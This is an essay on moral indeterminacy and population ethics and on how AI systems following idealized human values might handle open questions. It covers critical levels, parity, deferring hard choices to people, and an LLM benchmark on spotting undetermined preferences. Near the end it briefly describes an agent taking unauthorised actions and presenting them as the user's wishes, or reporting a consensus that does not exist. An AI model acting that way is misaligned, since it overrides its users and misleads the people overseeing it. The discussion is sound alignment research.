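Some verdicts are unknown only because they are hard to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that 78 to 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition. A perfect extrapolation would reveal the exact figure, so the figure is defined even though the AI can't predict it exactly.

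### Adding twenty people

In population ethics, we can calculate the size of a gap. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) starts from the intuition that creating people is morally neutral in itself, so adding people has no value if it doesn't benefit those already alive. Broome later uses the term "neutral range" for the welfare levels at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) explains why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good" if the range contains more than one level. Suppose that adding a person at welfare 3 and adding the same person at welfare 6 were each exactly as good as adding nobody. The two additions would then be equally good, but the person is better off at 6 and nobody is worse off.

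In one model of the range, each life adds its welfare minus a critical level, the level at which an extra life makes no difference to how good the world is. Suppose it is indeterminate where this level lies between 0, the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and 10. If k is the critical level, adding 20 people at welfare 5 changes the value of the world by 20 × (5 − k). The table shows the result on five sharpenings, and then the result if the addition also benefits or harms people who already exist.

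| Critical level | Addition alone | With a total gain of 60 for existing people | With a total loss of 120 for existing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +160 | −20 |
| 2.5 | +50 | +110 | −70 |
| 5 | 0 | +60 | −120 |
| 7.5 | −50 | +10 | −170 |
| 10 | −100 | −40 | −220 |

The addition alone is worth anything from +100 to −100, so it is indeterminate whether it makes the world better. A gain of 60 for existing people would clearly be an improvement on its own, but it is indeterminate whether the gain and the addition together are an improvement. The combined change is definitely better only if existing people gain more than 100, and definitely worse only if they lose more than 100. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga note in *The structure of critical sets* that critical levels may also depend on how well off everyone is, so the range could differ from one choice to another.

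Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up gains and losses. Rabinowicz sets out the objection with small worlds, without relying on critical levels:

| World | Adam's welfare | Eve's welfare | Cain's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

Suppose that 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

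1. A and B are incommensurate, because they differ only in Cain's existence. So are D and C.
2. C is better than B, because Cain gains two units, Eve loses only one, and welfare is more equal.
3. So A is neither better than C nor equally good. If it were, A would be better than B.
4. A is better than D, because Eve is better off.
5. So C is not better than A. If it were, C would be better than D.
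6. So A and C are incommensurate.

Moving from A to C harms Eve and adds Cain at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad, yet C is not worse than A.

Broome considered this his most serious objection and gave up the intuition of neutrality. He also asked what could make the worlds incommensurate. The student's two loyalties differ in kind, but two worlds that differ only in one extra life contain only different amounts of the same value. Rabinowicz tries to defend the intuition against these objections, and Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that believers in parity can defend it too.

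### What gaps do for population ethics

Parfit used a similar idea to deal with a paradox. He described a series of worlds that starts with a large population whose lives are excellent and ends with a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. Each world has a slightly lower quality of life than the one before but many more people, and so seems better. If each really is better, and "better" is transitive, the last world is better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought an adequate moral theory must avoid it.

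His solution was that some of these worlds, like his novelist and poet, can be compared only imprecisely. The relation "not worse than" is not transitive. For the student, the risky crossing is not worse than staying, and staying is not worse than the safer crossing, but the risky crossing is worse than the safer one. Similarly, Parfit's last world could be worse than his first even if no world in the series were worse than the one before it. *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (Chang 2021) argues that imprecision, incomparability and indeterminacy all fail to solve the problem for some series of this kind, and that some worlds in the series are on a par with their predecessors.

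Gustaf Arrhenius is less impressed by what gaps can do. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he examines a theory by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, in which one population is at least as good as another only if it is so at every critical level in a range. Where the levels disagree, the populations are incommensurate. We can see how this works by calculating the value of four populations at both ends of the range from 0 to 10:

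| Population | Critical level 0 | Critical level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people at welfare 90 | +90 billion | +80 billion |
| 100 billion people at welfare 1 | +100 billion | −900 billion |
| 1 million people at welfare −100 | −100 million | −110 million |
| 1 billion people at welfare 5 | +5 billion | −5 billion |

If the critical level were fixed at 0, the hundred billion barely worthwhile lives would be better than the billion excellent ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. If it were fixed at 10, a million lives of torment would be better than a billion lives worth living. Arrhenius calls the general form of this result the Very Sadistic Conclusion. With a range of critical levels, neither conclusion follows, because different levels in the range rank each pair of populations differently.

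But the range also prevents us from saying that the excellent lives are at least as good as the barely worthwhile ones, or that the billion lives worth living are at least as good as the million lives of torment. Arrhenius thinks an acceptable theory should imply both claims. Making the excellent or tormented population larger doesn't help, because however large they are, a big enough population at welfare 1 or 5 makes the comparison incommensurate.

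He also doubts that anything about welfare could explain such large gaps. Many small gains may be hard to weigh against a few great losses, but the difficulty should end once there are enough small gains. Broome's proposal to treat the critical level as vague doesn't help, because it would then be indeterminate whether the lives worth living were better than the tormented ones. A smaller range would have the same problem as long as its upper end was above 0. So a reflector who accepted a range of critical levels would probably leave open some questions that most of us think are closed.

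### How far a gap spreads

Idealized selves who disagree about much may still agree on many things. None of the idealized selves that Carlsmith considers plausible would spend their resources eating bricks or torturing cats. How much is settled depends on how widely the admissible rankings differ.

For options that differ in two values, we can roughly estimate how often the ranking of a pair depends on the weighting. We plot the options on a graph with one value on each axis, measured in comparable units, and compare pairs that differ in random directions. If the first value may have anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the weight, the ranking depends on the weighting for roughly one pair in eight. If it may have anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the ranking depends on the weighting for 43 per cent of pairs.

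Far more comparisons stay undefined if there are many values and nothing limits their weights. One option is then definitely better than another only if it is better in every respect. With ten independent values, that is true of about one in 512 randomly chosen pairs. Real options are not random, but the calculation suggests that reflection would settle very little if people learned from it only which values matter. Even loose limits on how much each value matters would settle far more.

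Reflection may also change the values themselves. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, refining one's values can resolve some dilemmas between incommensurable values without putting them on a common scale. The student might realise, for example, that he most wants to avoid being a collaborator, which he could do without leaving his mother. But Yudkowsky points out that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase the spread in what they want as well as reduce it. Uncertainty about what kind of person to become may affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions".

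The critical level is a large question of this sort because it affects every choice that changes how many people will live. Each extra person widens the range of possible values by 10 units, so a policy that led to a billion more people would have a range 10 billion units wide. The problem also arises outside the neutral range. Adding 20 people at welfare 12 is definitely good, but it could be worth anything from 40 to 240 units. So it would be indeterminate whether we should add them or use the same resources to give existing people 100 units.

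Choices that don't affect the number of people remain settled. Adding 20 people at welfare 6 is 20 units better than adding 20 at welfare 5, because the critical level cancels out. It can also cancel out across separate choices. Suppose one policy would add 20 people at welfare 5, and another would prevent 20 other people from existing at welfare 6. It is indeterminate whether either policy is good on its own, but adopting both definitely loses 20 units. An AI that recorded only "no verdict" for each policy could adopt both without detecting the loss. It could calculate the loss if it kept the whole set of critical levels.

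## Ways to act where the target gives no answer

The voter who may or may not have promised to support Mary knows everything that happened at the party and still has to choose a name on the ballot. An AI system that followed people's idealized values would be in the same position wherever those values gave no answer. Williams looks for advice that someone in this position could use. Telling the voter to support Mary if and only if there was a promise doesn't help, because nothing settles whether there was one. A cautious rule against borderline wrongs doesn't help either. It would forbid both votes, since voting for Fred is a borderline case of breaking a promise and voting for Mary is a borderline case of supporting the worse candidate for no good reason.

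Williams compares three families of answer and picks out the best version of each, without choosing between them.

### Treating the gap as uncertainty

The voter could act like someone who has forgotten what they said. To adapt Williams's figures, suppose that voting for Mary is worth 1 if it keeps a promise and 0 if it doesn't, and that abstaining is worth 0.8 either way. A voter who thinks there is a 50% chance that they promised would value voting for Mary at 0.5, and so would abstain.

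That calculation assumes the voter is uncertain about a fact. If the uncertainty is instead about what morality demands, Williams thinks it should not enter the calculation. A vote for Mary would then be worth either 1 or 0, and the voter could not tell whether it was better than abstaining. Williams leans towards the factual reading but knows of no compelling argument for it.

It is also odd to be uncertain about something you know has no answer. Someone who has forgotten the evening can look for witnesses and hope there was no promise, but the voter who remembers everything has nothing to look for. Epistemicism would remove the oddity, because it holds that there is a hidden fact. Williams sets it aside because it relies on meanings that shift with usage, and the meanings of moral words seem too stable for that. Williams prefers a version that treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of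 the world and lets people be uncertain about it just as they are about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow. Its main fault is that if we should treat an indeterminate claim exactly like an unknown one, it is hard to say how the two differ.

This family also has trouble with unranked values. Someone with a bag of goods to donate can turn left to a charity for homeless people or right to one for the arts. Under the standard expected value calculation, both turns are permissible only if they have exactly equal expected value, so an extra penny for either charity would make the turn toward it the only permissible one, which is plainly wrong.

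### Changing the logic

Other theories treat borderline claims as neither true nor false (gap theories), both true and false (glut theories) or partly true (degree theories). Williams illustrates the difference with a bower bird that values blue things. The bird can peck right to get one more blue object, or left to get two that are borderline blue. If an object counts only when it is true that it is blue, pecking left adds nothing on a gap theory and two units on a glut theory. On a degree theory, two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, which is more than one blue object adds, while two at degree 0.4 add only 0.8.

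A moral code could work the same way. If it forbids an act only when it is true that the act breaks a promise, a gap theorist can tell the voter to support Fred. But rewording the code does not help much with the two charities, where the difficulty is weighing one good against another. So these theories also need a rule for cases in which "ought" itself is indeterminate.

A gap theorist thinks it is not true that either turn is permissible, or that either is impermissible. She can still give usable advice by forbidding an act only when it is true that the act is impermissible. A glut theorist thinks both turns are permissible and both are impermissible, and can allow an act whenever it is true that the act is permissible. Both rules let the donor turn either way, but they are too lenient in other cases. Suppose you have promised the bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue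 fork. You should bring the spoon, but both rules also allow the fork.

Williams thinks the degree theory does best, because it can support the rule of choosing the act whose permissibility is true to the highest degree. Under that rule, the spoon beats the fork, and the fork would beat a red knife. A weakness of the rule is that its parallel for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the act most likely to be right, sometimes gives terrible advice. Suppose a doctor has one drug that will partly cure a patient and two others that the doctor can't tell apart, one a complete cure and the other fatal. The doctor should prescribe the partial cure, even though it is certainly not the best drug.

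### Making a judgment call

The answer Williams has developed elsewhere keeps classical logic and holds that exactly one sharpening is correct, but that it is indeterminate which. Any choice is allowed unless it is definitely impermissible, so the voter may support either candidate. But someone who votes for Mary on these grounds must also resolve to treat such words as a promise on every later occasion, and in doing so judges that the original words were a promise. Without that resolution, the voter could repeat the student's mistake of refusing one boat and then accepting a worse one.

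The judgment has no basis, but to blame the voter for supporting Mary, a critic would have to make the equally groundless claim that there was no promise. The rule allows both the spoon and the fork, but Williams can still explain why a good person brings the spoon. Only the spoon is a reliable way to keep the promise. Unreliability is a fault in an agent even when the act turns out well, just as it is a fault in a coffee machine that sometimes makes excellent coffee.

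This also explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. The voter now believes supporting Mary was right, but knows the same process could easily have led to a vote for Fred. That arbitrariness is the main fault of the approach, and it would matter more in an AI system with many users. Copies of the system might settle the same question in opposite ways for different people, or, if they all settled it the same way, millions of people would get the same arbitrary answer.

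The three approaches can give very different verdicts on the student's third option, joining the Resistance group near his home. Suppose staying is worth 10 on one sharpening and 0 on the other, going is worth 0 and 10, and joining the local group is worth 9 on both. If he treats the sharpenings as equally likely, the local group has the highest average. But it is definitely not the best option, so if he ought to do what is best, joining it is definitely impermissible. The judgment-call rule then forbids it, and the degree rule ranks it last. That is hard to accept, since he would lose only one point by joining the group and might lose ten by staying or going. It may be a reason to doubt that only the best option is permissible.

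### Commitment and drifting

All three approaches assume that the student's question is indeterminate, but Chang thinks it is a fact that options like his are on a par. On her view, the student can commit to an option by putting himself behind it, which gives him a new reason for it and may make it the better option for him. Or he can drift into an option without standing behind it, which leaves the two on a par. If he stays with his mother, an onlooker might not be able to tell whether he committed or drifted until the next boat comes. He has a new reason to refuse that boat if he committed to his mother, but not if he drifted.

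A commitment, like a judgment call, carries over to later cases. But the voter judges that there was a promise all along, while the student, by committing, changes what he has reason to do. Chang's idea is close to Sartre's advice to invent, and it raises the same worry. If the student's reasons don't settle which option to commit to, it is unclear how committing could give him a new reason and not just a stronger wish. The idea is more plausible for a marriage or a career than for what a son owes his mother, because people do seem to acquire reasons by devoting themselves to a spouse or a job.

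In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang repeats her view that a coin toss may settle a borderline case but never a choice between options on a par. She also allows a coin toss when options are uncertain or incomparable. Allowing it under uncertainty seems too generous, since a patient who thinks one of two drugs is 90 per cent likely to be the right one should not toss a coin. Banning it for options on a par seems too strict. Wang counts choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday as a hard choice, but thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily.

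### Passing hard choices to people

Chang has turned this view into a proposal for AI. She accepts that machines will increasingly make decisions for people, but objects that current designs leave no room for hard choices. She wants a machine to recognize when options are on a par and then bring people into the decision. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang described two fundamental mistakes about human values in AI design. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project Chang leads to develop an alternative, and mentions recruitment and criminal justice as areas where AI systems already have complex roles.

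In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on the distortion at scale produces misalignment. She admits that the remedy will be expensive.

If Chang is right that people can create a reason for an option by committing to it, an AI system could not create that reason for them. Suppose a system correctly predicts that the student would commit to staying. The prediction doesn't give him that reason to stay, because he has not yet committed. A system that followed his extrapolated values would therefore have to consult the student himself, however well it had simulated his reflection.

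Wang points out that people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to recognize hard choices, so the difference between human and machine choice is not a problem in itself. It becomes more serious with AI because designers often intend it for more general use, with less direct supervision.

### Who commits, and for whom

It is less clear who should commit when a decision affects many people. Wang describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The simulation identifies policies that do worse than another on some measures and no better on any, and policymakers then choose among the rest. If officials commit to equal access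 between regions, it is not obvious that their commitment creates a reason for a patient who would have lived under another policy.

A hospital board may be able to commit the hospital to a value, but nobody is in a position to do that for humanity. People asked separately would commit to different values. A vote could settle what to do, but the people who lost would not have committed to the result.

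Referring choices to people also takes time. A self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment, and Wang notes that handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. Even when decisions can wait, referring them can require many people. If a system made a million decisions a day, 1 per cent were hard, and each hard one took a person ten minutes, it would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days. People could commit to general rules instead, as officials do for allocating donor livers, but a rule will settle some cases that they would have preferred to consider separately.

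Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether we should delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the size of the stakes or whether the decision is personal. A system that applied this test would first have to recognize the structure of the choice.

Letting the machine commit to an option might avoid referral. A system can raise the weight it gives to one objective, and the change will affect its later decisions, as a commitment does. But it is doubtful that a robot can put itself behind an option in Chang's sense, or that doing so could give the people it serves a new reason. Wang thinks current AI agents lack the autonomy to resolve hard choices by changing their own objectives, and that the benefits and drawbacks of giving them that autonomy are unclear. One likely drawback is that a system that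 could revise its objectives whenever it faced a hard choice would be difficult to keep aligned.

### Systems that can represent a gap

Wang argues that agents designed as optimizers cannot recognize incommensurability, because a system that combines its objectives into a single score always ranks one option higher or the two as equal. Other apparent signs of a hard choice are unreliable. A system that gives two options equal probability may just be uncertain or indifferent. A language model can describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks it is then playing the part of a decision-maker rather than weighing the options itself. Human behaviour is ambiguous too. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after long thought, and the booking doesn't show which.

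Wang's proposed remedy draws on a comparison by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz between a divided mind and a jury. The system would contain several scoring models that give its objectives slightly different weights. If one option scores highest in every model, the system prefers it. If the options score equally in every model, it is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. Models that ranked Lisbon and Barcelona differently would normally still do so if Lisbon became slightly cheaper, so the system passes the small-improvement test.

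Each of these models is itself an optimizer, so the limitation seems to come from relying on a single scale, not from optimizing as such. The proposal also leaves designers the difficult part, deciding which weights to include. The system could detect that a choice was hard but not why, because the models would disagree in the same way whether their weights were sharpenings of a vague word, equally reasonable preferences or engineers' guesses at one correct weighting. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it.

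A different argument for representing gaps comes from assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose preferences it has to learn. The machine can act, do nothing, or defer by letting the person accept or stop its plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that deferring is always optimal if the machine is uncertain about the person's preferences and the person chooses without error. If the person makes errors and the machine is certain, deferring is never optimal. In 1,000 simulations, machines that kept only a best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

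If the student said "stay" on some days and "go" on others, a machine designed on the assumption that he had a complete ranking would treat the reversals as errors. It might then defer to him less, even though he should decide this question for himself. A machine that allowed for incomplete preferences could avoid treating the reversals as errors. Deferring to him would not reveal a ranking, since he has none, but it would leave the decision to him.

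*Learning the Value of Value Learning* showed that refining one's values can sometimes, though not always, remove the conflict by revealing an option that is better on every dimension. Suppose the student first thinks of his two aims as living at home and serving in an army. Joining the local Resistance group is then second best for each. But he may realise that he wants his mother to have a son who is both nearby and at peace with himself, and that he wants to hinder the occupation more than he wants to wear a uniform. Joining the local group might then be better in both respects than staying at home or leaving to join the army.

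### Whether language models notice that a question is open

None of this helps if a system fails to notice that a question is open. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used 3,360 prompts about what a set of stated preferences implies and 3,660 about finding arrangements that meet a given standard.

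Some questions were about bundles of items. If someone ranks four dishes, the ranking does not settle whether they would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third. When a complete ranking of 50 items settled which of two bundles was better, all four models answered correctly every time. When the ranking left this open, GPT-5.2 identified that in 17 per cent of cases and the other three models never did. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle contained only that item and the other contained 20. Their answers rarely stated that this was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues also gave credit for stating the assumption, no model scored above 23 per cent.

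Giving the models an explicit option to answer "insufficient information" had mixed results. In one test, they had to compare two items using 150 stated preferences between other pairs. When the preferences did not settle the question, Claude never recognised this in an open-ended format but always did when it could choose that option. When the preferences did settle the question, offering the option cut Claude's accuracy from 100 to 33 per cent. Letting the models write code did not help with undetermined bundles, because they wrote the same assumptions into their programs.

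Other tasks might have no solution. One was to pair members of two groups so that no two people who weren't paired with each other would both like each other at least as much as their own partners. When the models could answer that no such arrangement existed, they detected more of the impossible cases but also wrongly called more of the solvable ones impossible.

These questions are not indeterminate in the strict sense. A person may well prefer one of the bundles even though the ranking doesn't show it. If no arrangement meets the standard, that is a definite fact, which makes the case more like a dilemma. Hosseini and colleagues could check every answer with an algorithm, but no such algorithm exists for the student's question, so moral indeterminacy is probably harder to recognise.

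An AI system that reflected on people's behalf would probably meet open questions at many steps. Hosseini and colleagues warn that an agent might do things its user never authorised and present them as the user's wishes, and that a system combining many people's preferences might report a consensus that does not exist. Such mistakes would be even harder to notice when a system predicts what people would conclude after reflection, because there is nobody who has completed that reflection and could object. If the system settled 20 independent questions without saying so, and each had two possible answers, it could reach any of more than a million sets of conclusions and present one of them as what the person would have thought.

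### Choosing a response

What a system can achieve once it has noticed a gap depends on the cause.

| Response | If the ranking is vague | If the options are on a par | If every option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an option | Permissible if the option is not definitely wrong, but a later pick may conflict with it | Settles what to do but creates no new reason | Does wrong, perhaps more seriously than necessary |
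| Randomize | Gives each option a chance, though there is no right answer to find | Chang rejects this; Wang accepts arbitrary picking in minor cases | May be fair to people with equal claims, but the act is still wrong |
| Defer to a person | Hands over the judgment call without adding any facts | Allows the person to commit | Allows the person to choose which wrong to do and take responsibility for it |
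| Commit | Settles later cases in the same way, without grounds | Can create a reason, if a person makes the commitment | Does not make the act permissible |
| Keep options open | Gives people time to refine their values or concepts | Gives people time to commit | Helps only if a permissible option might appear |

A system will often be unable to tell a vague ranking from parity, but it can handle both fairly well by referring important choices to the people they affect, recording their decisions and applying them to later cases. If the ranking is vague, this prevents a series of choices that leaves people definitely worse off. If the options are on a par, it respects any commitment those people have made. The system would also have to check whether they had committed or only drifted, because a student who drifted into staying has not decided against taking the next boat.

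Yudkowsky recommended keeping options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable. Delay is rarely neutral, though, even if it sounds like the safest response. Sartre's student is staying with his mother while he waits, and both of Sophie's children die if she refuses to choose.

If every option is wrong, a system that does the least serious wrong should not treat the matter as closed. If the student goes to England, he may still owe his mother an explanation and whatever help he can send.
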